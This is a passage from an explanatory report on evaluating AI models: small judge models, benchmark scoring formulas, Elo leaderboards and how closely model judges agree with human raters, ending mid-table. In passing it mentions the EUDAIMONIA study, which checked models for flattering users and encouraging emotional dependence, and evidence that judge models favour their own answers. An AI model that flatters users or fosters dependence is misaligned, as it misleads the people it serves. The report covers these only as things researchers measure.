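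Brabant also warns against reading too much into a high correlation with human ratings when a study covers only one system. A metric that measured only how easy each question was would correlate somewhat with human ratings, because the system answers easy questions better and people tend to rate those answers higher. But it would give two competing systems identical scores. Testing at least two systems on the same questions helps expose this problem.

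Vendors make further choices when they compare tools. In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) found that Ragas faithfulness classified 66.9% of answers correctly in a test that favoured their own judge. They counted an answer as unfaithful only if it scored below 50%, so the answer with the invented $200 fee, which scored 75%, would have passed. *Deepchecks* (2026) compares the company's own tool with Ragas and another rival, LangSmith. Neither rival gives a single pass-or-fail verdict, so Deepchecks combined each rival's metrics in the way it says gave that rival its best score.

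### Why vendors train small judges

A frontier model is often too slow to serve as a guardrail and too expensive to grade all live traffic. Some companies also cannot send customers' data to an outside model. A small judge that a company runs on its own computers can solve all three problems.

Galileo sells small judges called Luna-2 to companies with heavy traffic. Each judge answers a question, such as whether a document supports an answer, with a single token, "true" or "false". The software reads the probabilities of the two tokens and calculates:

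score = *p*(true) / (*p*(true) + *p*(false))

A judge model that produces only one token, "true" or "false", can be scored by dividing the probability of "true" by the combined probability of both. If "true" has a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, the score is 0.75. This method is fast, but the judge gives no reason for its verdict. Galileo trains a small add-on for each metric, and hundreds of them can share one base model on a single graphics processor.

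Goel, Dsouza and colleagues (2026), in *Luna-2*, who work at Galileo, compared the cost and delay on a typical guardrail task with about 1,250 tokens of input:

| Judge | Cost per 1,000 evaluations | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Luna-2, 3 billion parameters | $0.01 | 0.15 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.75 | 2.8 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | $3.60 | 3.0 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low thinking | $5.85 | 6.9 seconds |
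| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $8.20 | 6.7 seconds |

At these rates, checking a million answers a day on one metric would cost $10 a day with Luna-2 and $3,600 with GPT-4.1. Elsewhere in the paper, Goel and colleagues put GPT-4.1 at $2.00 per 1,000 evaluations, which would still be 200 times the price of Luna-2. The comparison dates from February 2026 and doesn't include the newest models.

Speed also depends on the length of the text. On one common type of processor, the same Luna-2 model takes 0.15 seconds for 500 tokens but 20 seconds for 100,000, which is too long for a live conversation. Galileo's *Scaling Evaluation Infrastructure* advertises times under 0.05 seconds, but the fastest time in the paper is 0.1 seconds. Splunk's *Eval-G1 evaluation models* describes similar single-token judges that return verdicts in about a third of a second and cost up to 98% less than a frontier judge.

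### How accurate the small judges are

The main accuracy figures for Lynx, GLIDER and Luna-2 come from the companies that made them. Patronus AI, which has since retired its evaluation platform, released Lynx and GLIDER in 2024.

Lynx checks whether an answer is faithful to a document, explains its reasoning and ends with "PASS" or "FAIL". Patronus AI made it by training Llama 3 models on 2,400 examples. The company also built the test, HaluBench, from six existing datasets. For four of them, it had GPT-4o slightly alter correct answers to make them wrong.

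The larger version of Lynx averaged 87.4% accuracy across the six datasets, against 86.5% for GPT-4o. This lead depends on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions on which Lynx was 8.3 points ahead. Without that set, GPT-4o would have led by 87.4% to 86.8%. Lynx did worst on RAGTruth, which contains errors that models made in ordinary use, scoring 80.2% against GPT-4o's 84.3%. Only 160 of the 900 answers in RAGTruth contain hallucinations, so a judge that passed every answer would have scored 82.2%.

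GLIDER is a smaller model (3.8 billion parameters) that grades text against any rubric the user supplies and highlights the phrases that most influenced its score. Deshpande, Ravi and colleagues (2024) report in *GLIDER* that its scores had a correlation of 0.615 with human ratings on FLASK, a set of model answers with detailed rubrics. GPT-4o reached 0.610, a difference within GLIDER's margin of error. Averaged over all the rating tests, GPT-4o's correlation was higher, at 0.548 compared with GLIDER's 0.534. Training raised GLIDER's average from 0.328, the figure for the small model it started from.

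The paper also reports 91% agreement with humans, based on three annotators who judged whether the scores and explanations in 100 of GLIDER's outputs were right. Reviewers may agree with a score more often when they see it alongside a plausible explanation than when they grade the answer from scratch.

Goel and colleagues tested Luna-2 on five tasks and compared it with GPT-4.1, which graded every answer three times. They used F1, which combines precision (the share of cases a judge marks positive that really are positive) and recall (the share of real positives it finds). Luna-2's F1 was within 0.03 of GPT-4.1's on every task and slightly higher on two. Galileo made or relabelled four of the five test sets.

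On the test of whether documents support an answer, Luna-2 scored 0.95 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96. But about 4,400 of the 5,000 answers were supported, so a judge that approved every answer would score 0.94 if "supported" is the positive class. Three of the seven base models that Galileo tried had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1.00, almost exactly what approving everything would produce. The version that scored 0.95 had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.96. On the same assumption, it would have approved about half of the unsupported answers.

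## What do the published scores measure?

Benchmarking services reduce thousands of pass-or-fail results on each test to one headline score. The same results can give a high score under one formula and a low score under another.

### Repeated attempts

A model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so many tests have it attempt each question several times. Artificial Analysis counts the results of five attempts in these ways:

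| Score | Definition | Expected score if every attempt succeeds with chance *p* | When *p* is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Average share of attempts that are correct | *p* | 90% |
| pass@5 | Share of questions with at least one correct attempt | 1 − (1 − *p*)^5 | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | Share of questions with five correct attempts | *p*^5 | 59% |

The formulas assume that every question is equally hard and that attempts are independent. In practice, some questions are easy for a model and others are impossible. A model that always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and always fails the rest would score 90% on all three measures. A large gap between pass@1 and pass^5 therefore means that the model's success on some questions varies from one attempt to the next.

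The service uses pass@1 for most tests, but pass^5 for AA-AnalystAgent, its spreadsheet test. It reasons that an analyst agent is useful only if people don't have to recheck its answers. Pass^5 is a strict measure of that. A company that asks each question once would still get a correct answer 90% of the time from the model in the last column. Pass@5 is more relevant when someone can easily pick out a correct attempt, for instance by running tests on five versions of a program.

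### Rubric scores

For tests with rubrics, the all-pass rate is the share of attempts that meet every criterion, and the mean-pass rate is the average share of criteria met. If a model meets each criterion with probability *c*, independently of the others, it meets all *n* criteria of a task with probability *c*^*n*.

A model that meets each criterion 95% of the time would meet all the criteria in a 55-criterion legal task only 6% of the time (0.95^55). At 98% per criterion, it would do so 33% of the time. GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per task, so 95% per criterion gives an all-pass rate of about 51%. A low all-pass rate may therefore reflect a long rubric more than poor work, and all-pass rates from tests with different rubric lengths are not comparable.

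In practice, missed criteria tend to cluster in the same tasks. Muse Wonder Full met 96.1% of the criteria in Vals AI's run of the Harvey legal tasks. From that score, the formula predicts an all-pass rate of about 11% for a typical task, but the model reached 23.3% because its misses were concentrated in some tasks.

The average share of criteria met also depends on how a service calculates it. In GDP.pdf, every attempt counts equally. In the legal test LAB-AA, the service pools all the criteria, so tasks with longer rubrics count for more. If a model meets all 44 criteria on one task and 45 of 90 on another, equal weighting gives 75% and pooling gives 66%.

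HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, also adjusts scores for length. A reply earns points for the criteria it meets and loses points for specified faults. The headline score then drops by 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and rises by the same amount for every 500 below. A 3,000-character reply that earns 60% of the points ends up with 54%, while a 1,000-character reply that earns 50% ends up with 56%. The adjustment reduces the benefit of mentioning everything, but it makes the headline score a measure of brevity as well as medical content.

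### Hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, lets models decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The test also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Declining to answer leaves it unchanged, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

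Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 37% and a hallucination rate of 84% for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, a model released in July. The model gave wrong answers to 84% of the 63% of questions it didn't get right, or 53% of all questions. Its net score was therefore 37 − 53 = −16. The previous version had the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of 95%, which gave it a net score of −23. The new version scored higher because it more often declined to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

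The hallucination rate here is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it either answered wrongly or declined, not the share of its answers that are false. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 2, while model B answers 20 correctly, gets 40 wrong and declines 40. Model A has a hallucination rate of 90% and model B has one of 50%, although model B gave more than twice as many false answers.

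The Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score. With DeepSeek's figures, these components would add 3.7 and 0.8 points to the index, or 4.5 in total. A model that declined every question would get 5 points from them.

LAB-AA reports hallucinations too, but as an average number per task, and it leaves out runs in which the agent failed to produce usable work. Hallucination figures from the two tests therefore cannot be compared directly.

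### Elo ratings

A pairwise comparison has no pass mark, so the service has to work out each model's rating from its wins and losses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, *R*:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) ÷ 400))

| Rating gap | Predicted win rate for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
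| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Software finds the ratings that make the recorded results most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. If there were only two models and one won 76 of 100 comparisons, its rating would be about 200 points higher. With many models, the software can also use shared opponents to estimate the gap between two models that were never compared directly.

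On the November 2026 leaderboard for GDPval-AA, which compares files that models produce for office tasks, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1,866 and the older Claude Opus 5 fifteenth at 1,730. With a gap of 136 points, the newer model would be expected to win about 69% of comparisons between the two. The gap doesn't measure how much better the winning work was. If two models' reports differed only in that one model's tables were always slightly neater, a judge could choose that model's report every time, and the gap would be very large.

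A rating can also mix quality with reliability. In Code2Video-AA, a video that fails to render loses to any video that renders, so a model whose code often breaks gets a lower rating even if its finished videos are good.

#### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

The service adopted Crowd-BT, the correction for judges' mistakes described earlier, in September 2026. If a model wins a share *w* of its comparisons against another, and the judge recognizes the better answer with probability *q*, the win rate with a perfect judge would be:

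*p* = (*w* − (1 − *q*)) ÷ (2*q* − 1)

The estimate of *q* has a large effect on the ratings. For a model that wins 70% of its comparisons with another, the results are:

| Judge quality | Win rate with a perfect judge | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 147 |
| 90% | 75% | 191 |
| 80% | 83% | 280 |

A service could therefore widen or narrow the gaps between scores across a whole leaderboard by revising *q*, even if the models produced no new outputs. Because *q* is based on the judges' past verdicts, a preference they all share, such as one for polished formatting, would look like consistency, and the formula would not remove it.

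The correction also does nothing about judges' mistakes in the rubric scores behind AA-Briefcase's simulated matches, because code decides those matches.

#### Anchors

The formula uses only differences, so adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. To fix the scale, a service gives one competitor a set rating, called the anchor. Artificial Analysis' tests use different anchors (the words in brackets are settings for how much reasoning a model does):

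| Test | Anchor |
|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2, June 2026 | Human expert work at 1,000 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1, September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) at 1,600 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | GPT-5.5 (medium) at 1,000 |
| Code2Video-AA | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) at 1,000 |

A rating of 1,500 therefore means something different in each test. Artificial Analysis reported that in early June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had 1,890 points on the first GDPval-AA scale and GPT-5.5 had 1,769. When version 2 replaced that scale later in the month, they had 1,638 and 1,531. Both ratings fell by about 250 points, but the gap between them only narrowed from 121 to 107, and Claude's predicted win rate against GPT-5.5 went from 67% to 65%.

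### From a rating to an index

The Intelligence Index combines Elo ratings with percentages. It converts a model's AA-Briefcase rating using the formula described earlier, (rating − 500) ÷ 2,000, and counts any result below 0 as 0 and any result above 1 as 1. The test has a weight of 15%, so a rating of 1,500 adds 7.5 points to the index and a rating of 1,700 adds 9.

The weights imply an exchange rate between very different achievements. With everything else unchanged, a model could gain one index point in any of these ways:

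| Test | Improvement worth one index point |
|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 133 rating points, enough to beat its former self 68% of the time |
| GDP.pdf | 100 more perfect answers out of 500 attempts |
| HLE-Diamond | 100 more correct answers out of 1,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | About 20 more successful attempts out of 198 |

These improvements count equally only because the service chose weights that reflect what it considers important. A company that mainly wants a coding agent could reasonably choose different weights.

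The index freezes a model's rating when the model is added, while the rating on a test's own leaderboard can change as new opponents arrive. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* records that Claude Fable 5 had 1,818 points in June 2026 and roughly 1,756 in July. Without the freeze, this drop would have lowered the model's index score by 0.6 points at the 20% weight the test then had. But freezing also means that models added months apart have ratings fitted against different sets of opponents.

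### Different versions and services

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an index score of 52 in April and 44 in June, after a new version of the index introduced harder tests and different weights. Someone who compared the April score with another model's June score would have overestimated DeepSeek V4 Pro by 8 points.

In the smaller August update, GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-4o as the grader for Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3 235B for a test of long documents, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis reported that most models' scores barely changed, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

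The new judges may not account for that whole gain, because the update also changed τ³-Banking, a customer-service test, and fixed errors in its grading. The three tests with new judges had a combined weight of 30%, so their scores would have had to rise by 9 points on average to produce the gain alone. The τ³-Banking score, with a weight of 14%, would have had to rise by 19 points. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed.

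Replacing old questions can lower scores as well. CritPt, a test of research-level physics, has 70 problems in its second version. Seven leading models solved 30 of these in every attempt, so the index now uses only the other 40. A model that solves all 30 of the easier problems and half of the harder ones would score 71% on the full set and 50% on the 40 that the index uses.

Services make these changes because a test no longer distinguishes between models once nearly all of them pass it. But after each change, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep the index stable while companies launched major models. It then released six versions by the end of November. It recalculates models' scores for a new version, so it is safest to compare scores from the same version of the leaderboard.

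Two services can also publish different scores for the same model on the same tasks. On GDP.pdf, Surge AI opens the original files with each developer's document reader, so its scores reflect the reader as well as the model. Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself because users cannot see how these readers work and developers can change them. This makes the comparison between models more even, but a customer who uploads a PDF may get a result closer to Surge AI's. The two services also use different judges, so a gap between their scores could come from the document processing, the judge or both.

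A third-party platform may calculate a benchmark's headline score differently from the benchmark's developer. Handshake AI's VIALS benchmark tests whether models can interpret scientific images, and its headline score is average accuracy over three runs without tools. Artificial Analysis gives models tools and reports pass^3, the share of tasks they get right in all three attempts. A model with an 80% chance of success on every attempt would score 80% by the first formula and 51% by the second, even if the tools made no difference.

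### The dispute over the human baseline

When GDPval-AA v2 launched in June 2026, it was the most heavily weighted test in the index, at 20%. The announcement set human performance at 1,000 points but didn't describe the human work behind that figure. According to systems-analysis.ru, the baseline was work that human experts delivered for the tasks.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI and innovation, criticised the test on the day of the announcement. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), he objected that AI models were judging other models on public questions and that it was unclear how the service had established the human rating. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA Benchmark Criticized* (2026) reports that he made a similar complaint about the first version in April, when Gemini 3.1 was the only judge. Version 2 replaced the single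 judge with a panel of three, but the judges were still AI models and the questions still public.

The launch ratings show why the baseline mattered. Claude Fable 5 was rated 818 points above human work, so its predicted win rate against human experts was 99%. GPT-5.5 was rated 1,531, which gave it a predicted win rate of about 95%. In OpenAI's original study, from September 2025, paid experts judged the best model's work to be as good as or better than human work on just under half of the tasks.

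Models improved a lot between the two studies, so the figures don't contradict each other. But the higher figures come from AI judges, which may favour the kind of work that AI models produce. They may also rest on few direct comparisons between human work and the top models. The service mostly pairs models with similar ratings, so it may have estimated much of the gap through a chain of comparisons with weaker models.

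Mercor, the company behind the APEX benchmarks, gave more detail about its own human baseline. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. They averaged about 37%, with individual results from 0% to about 90%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts at four tasks. The study is small, and Mercor ran it on its own benchmark. But readers can see that "human" here means a junior accountant doing a well-defined task, and that individual scores varied widely.

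In September 2026, GDPval-AA v2.1 replaced the human anchor with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The service lists this as a change to how it sets the scale and doesn't connect it with Mollick's criticism. A model is a convenient anchor because the service can run it again if the tasks or tools change, whereas redoing the human work would mean hiring experts. But a rating of 1,000 no longer represents human work, so the current ratings can't show whether a model does better than a professional. The next month, the service removed GDPval-AA from the index.

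The newer AA-Briefcase is also anchored to a model. When it launched in June, Mollick asked where its human comparison scores were, according to Blockchain.News' *AA Briefcase Benchmark Reveals Claude Leads, Costs* (2026).

### Confidence intervals

The top three models on the November GDPval-AA leaderboard had ratings of 1,866, 1,857 and 1,856, with 95% confidence intervals of ±25 to ±27 points. If the errors are independent, the gap between two such models has a 95% interval of about ±37 points. The order of the top three could easily be due to chance. Qwen4 Max, in seventh place with 1,809 points, was 57 points behind the leader, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

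The service calculates these intervals with a "sandwich estimator", which measures uncertainty by how widely the actual verdicts scatter around the fitted statistical model's predictions. The intervals account for chance in which comparisons the service drew, but not for how a language model's rating would change if it redid the tasks, because each model produces only one submission per task. For Code2Video-AA, the service notes that its intervals leave out variation across repeated runs and across the briefs that describe the videos.

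The number of tasks also limits the precision of percentage scores. A score of 60% on the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond has a margin of error of about ±3 points if the questions are a random sample of similar ones. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, each attempted three times. The same score there has a margin of about ±7 points if all 198 attempts are independent, but about ±12 if a model always gets the same result on a given task. Repeating tasks reduces the random variation in a model's results on those tasks, but not the error from having few of them.

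Breakdowns of a score are even less precise than the overall score. LAB-AA has only five tasks in each area of law, and with three judges, the score for an area can only change in steps of one fifteenth, or 6.7 points. A single task can change a model's score for an area by 20 points.

These intervals do not account for faults that affect every comparison in the same way, such as a wrong reference answer, a harness that suits some models better, or a preference that all the judges share. A larger sample would narrow the intervals without correcting these faults.

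In April 2026, Blockchain.News reported an interval of ±1 point for the index as a whole. Claude Opus 4.7 then had 57.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 57.2 and GPT-5.4 had 56.8, so the three models were tied by that measure. In August, Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, well outside such an interval, although only the grading and the tests had changed.

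## How closely do model judges agree with human raters?

To test a model judge, researchers usually have people grade some of the same outputs and measure how often the judge's verdicts match theirs. This share, called raw agreement, is hard to interpret because it depends on the mix of good and bad outputs and on how often people agree with each other.

### Chance agreement and the human comparison

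Suppose a person and a judge each grade 100 answers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Person fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 answers. But each of them passes 90% of the answers, so they would agree on about 82% even if the judge picked its 90 passes at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

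κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

If a person passes 90 of 100 answers and a model judge agrees with the person on 88, the judge does so less often than one that passes everything, which would agree on 90 and have a kappa of 0. If the person and the model judge each passed half the answers and still agreed on 88, kappa would be 0.76.

A kappa of 0.33 may be low because the task is hard to grade. If a second person with the same totals agreed with the first on 90 answers, the kappa between them would be 0.44, a fairer target for the judge than 1.

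A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose every answer has one correct grade and two people each get 10% of the grades wrong, independently. They will agree on 82% of answers, while a judge that made no mistakes would agree with each of them on 90%.

### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that a strong model judge agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. Many later papers cite this finding. The researchers wrote 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered, from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes.

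GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, with the answers in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, the researchers counted it as a tie. On the opening questions, the results were:

| Votes counted | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Only those where both sides chose a winner | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The widely cited figure is in the second row, which leaves out about a third of the comparisons. On the follow-up questions, GPT-4 still agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were left out. With ties included, it agreed with them 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 67% of the time.

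Excluding ties also makes weaker judges look better. On about 3,000 votes from the Chatbot Arena website, GPT-4 agreed with visitors 87% of the time and an early Claude model 84% when ties were excluded. With ties included, the figures were 64% and 53%. The Claude model gave a clear verdict less often, so excluding ties removed many of the cases it had trouble judging.

The average also depends on which models the judge compares. GPT-4 agreed with people close to 100% of the time when one model was far better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were closely matched. Someone choosing between the top few models on a leaderboard is comparing closely matched models, so the 70% is more relevant to them than the 85%.

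When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. People found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included points people had missed, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people when it is wrong.

### Professional work

GDPval is OpenAI's set of professional tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare a model's work on these tasks with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, that made the same comparisons in much less time.

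The researchers gave each verdict a score of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it preferred the human's. For an expert's score *H* and the automated grader's score *A*:

agreement = average of 1 − |*H* − *A*|

If one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, that counts as half an agreement. By this measure, the automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8%.

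The five-point difference understates the gap, because coin flips would score 50% by this formula. The automated grader achieved about three quarters of the experts' agreement above that level. Even this comparison may be generous to the automated grader, because a grader could score well above 50% on a weak model's work by always preferring the human's. Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weaker models.

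Patwardhan and colleagues didn't report kappa or the similar Krippendorff's alpha because they considered these less suited to ordered scores. But Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered scores, so they could have used it to correct for chance agreement.

The grader did worse on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models, and the researchers link this to evidence that models favour their own answers. They also left out 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, for example when a task required internet access. They still recommend human experts for grading. Artificial Analysis uses the same 220 tasks in GDPval-AA but newer judges, so the 66% figure doesn't show how accurate those judges are.

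A later study, *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), found that a model judge agreed with experts better than they agreed with each other, though its scores still differed from theirs. For the study, 47 business experts wrote 413 questions based on real decisions they knew from work in Europe. Two experts then graded each answer from six models. They scored it on a five-part rubric, marked a checklist written for that question, and ranked the six answers. The study's only judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did the same.

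The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

| Ranking based on | Two experts | Judge and one expert | Judge and the experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Rubric scores | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

On direct preference, two experts agreed on the order of about 67% of pairs, while the model judge and an expert agreed on about 74%.

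The judge also ranked the six models in the same overall order as the experts, but its scores were more spread out. The experts' average rubric scores ranged from 3.04 for Mistral Large to 4.14 for Claude Fable 5. The judge's ranged from 2.72 to 4.54, a range about two thirds wider. On the checklists, the judge scored every model lower than the experts did, especially the weaker ones. It gave Mistral Large 27.2%, compared with the experts' 37.8%.

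Arnal and colleagues argue that the judge's higher correlations are an artifact of its more widely spread scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scores doesn't change. Perhaps the judge was more consistent than a single expert, who needed about five hours to grade the six answers to one question.

A high correlation with human raters doesn't make a model judge's scores accurate. In EuroExec, an answer counts as solving the task if it meets at least 60% of the checklist and averages at least 3 out of 5 on the rubric. A stricter judge could turn many passes into failures without changing the order of the models.

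### Scores on a rubric

A judge's instructions also affect its accuracy. The research organisation RAND compared five ways to have a model score open-ended answers in a study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*:

- **Single rubric:** the judge gets the whole rubric and scoring scale in one prompt.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
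- **List of items:** the judge checks one item at a time, and software adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and software gives each a weight.
- **Prompt optimisation:** software searches for the wording that gives the smallest errors on artificial examples.

They tested five models as judges on four sets of work that experts had already scored. The table shows how far the scores were from the experts' on average, as a share of the scoring scale. All the judge's results are for GPT-4.1:

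| Method | Student essays | Biology answers | Replies to harmful requests | Agents ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 12.0% | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Metaprompting | 13.1% | 12.9% | 43.6% | 13.3% |
| List of items | – | 14.4% | – | 8.6% |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6% | – | 23.5% | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2% | 12.2% | 46.9% | 18.8% |
| People without expertise | 15.9% | 18.7% | – | – |

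The single rubric was the best or nearly the best method on all four. Metaprompting did slightly better on the essays, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On replies to harmful requests, the rewritten rubric more than quadrupled GPT-4.1's error. Dev and colleagues suggest that the extra detail can add noise, and that prompt optimisation may have fitted the artificial examples too closely.

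Checking one item at a time seemed to help weaker judges. On the biology answers, it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. Artificial Analysis grades GDP.pdf similarly but with a much newer judge, so the results from these older models may not apply there.

The report's summary says that the single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with Prometheus, an older model trained for grading, and GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family. The reduction isn't an improvement over human graders.

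The comparison with human graders was small. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays, and three research assistants with little training in the subject graded 48 biology answers. After allowing for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers. Only the difference on the essays was statistically significant. Grading with GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as human grading.

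The study treats the experts' scores as correct and doesn't report how much they differed from one expert to another. Its results are therefore a reason to consider using a model judge instead of untrained graders, but they don't show that a model judge can replace an expert.

### Research proposals and scientific formulas

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models agree with AI safety researchers about which of two project proposals is more promising, a decision experienced researchers often have to make before anyone knows how a project will turn out. The researchers read pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test includes only labels in which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues see it as a way to measure progress towards automating safety research, which requires models to do well at tasks whose results are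 hard to verify.

Claude Fable 5, the best-scoring model, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced human. Random choices would match about half the time, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.20 and 0.54. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so its true rate could be close to chance.

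A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote very little and couldn't search the web. More time might raise both agreement figures. But using only labels given with strong confidence probably raised the human figure, since people are likely to agree less on proposals they feel unsure about.

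Model judges have done much better on narrower scientific questions. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose formulas to explain scientific data. One judge, GPT-5.4 mini, ran code to check whether each formula met a fixed list of scientific requirements, and also compared formulas with a hidden correct one. Another judge, GPT-4.1, assessed whether models had reproduced published formulas from memory.

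Five experts labelled 135 items for each of three judging tasks. The model judges' agreement with the experts' majority verdict, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for scientific requirements, 0.84 for matching the hidden formula and 0.77 for memorisation. Each kappa was within the range found between pairs of experts.

This comparison slightly favours the judges, because a majority answer is more reliable than one expert's. Suppose five experts each make independent mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no questions. Any two of them would agree on 82% of questions, but a judge that made mistakes just as often would agree with the majority on about 89%. A judge could therefore fall within the experts' range even if it were somewhat less accurate than a typical expert.

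The judges in this study could check formulas against explicit requirements, while those in TASTE had to assess whole proposals. That probably explains part of the difference, though the studies also used different models. EuroExec offers some evidence from within a single study, where two experts agreed more closely on the checklist than on which answer they preferred, as did the judge and an expert.

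Some studies also check whether different judges produce the same ranking. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to check 26 models for behaviour such as flattering users or encouraging emotional dependence. When GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro judged instead, the rank correlations were at least 0.96, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of judge. This doesn't show that people would agree with any of the judges, since they may all make the same mistakes.

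### The alternative annotator test

It is hard to know how close a judge's agreement must be to the human figure before the judge can replace a person. Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the alternative annotator test for this decision in 2025. ("Annotator" is the usual word in this field for someone who labels data.) It works like this:

1. Several people and the model label the same items.
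2. The researcher sets one person's labels aside.
3. The researcher compares how well the model matches the remaining people with how well the absent person matches them.
4. A statistical test determines whether the model does at least as well as that person, within a fixed margin. The margin depends on what kind of annotators the people are.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of them.

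Suppose Ana's labels match those of her two colleagues 80% of the time and the model's match them 78% of the time. If the margin is 10 points, the model's 2-point shortfall is acceptable, provided there are enough items to rule out a true shortfall of more than 10 points. Researchers may accept a small loss because the model is much cheaper.

The test requires the same people to label every item. Crowd workers often label a few items and leave, and many datasets don't record who labelled what. Of the 20 datasets that Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, examined, 11 didn't meet the requirements of this test or a similar one. Their new version, in which Calderon and Dror were also involved, doesn't need to know who gave each label:

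1. Software draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each.
2. It makes a copy in which the model's label replaces one of the three.
3. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both sets of labels. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it also works with more than two raters.
4. It repeats these steps several hundred times. The model passes if, in about 95% of the samples, the mixed group's agreement is no more than a small margin below the human group's.

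The default margin for groups of three is a tenth of the human disagreement:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If human agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so agreement in the mixed group has to stay above 0.56. This means replacing one person may increase disagreement by no more than 10%.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models, with 300 items from each dataset. Three datasets show how the results can differ:

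| Dataset | Human agreement | Minimum for the mixed group | Mixed groups' agreement | Models that passed |
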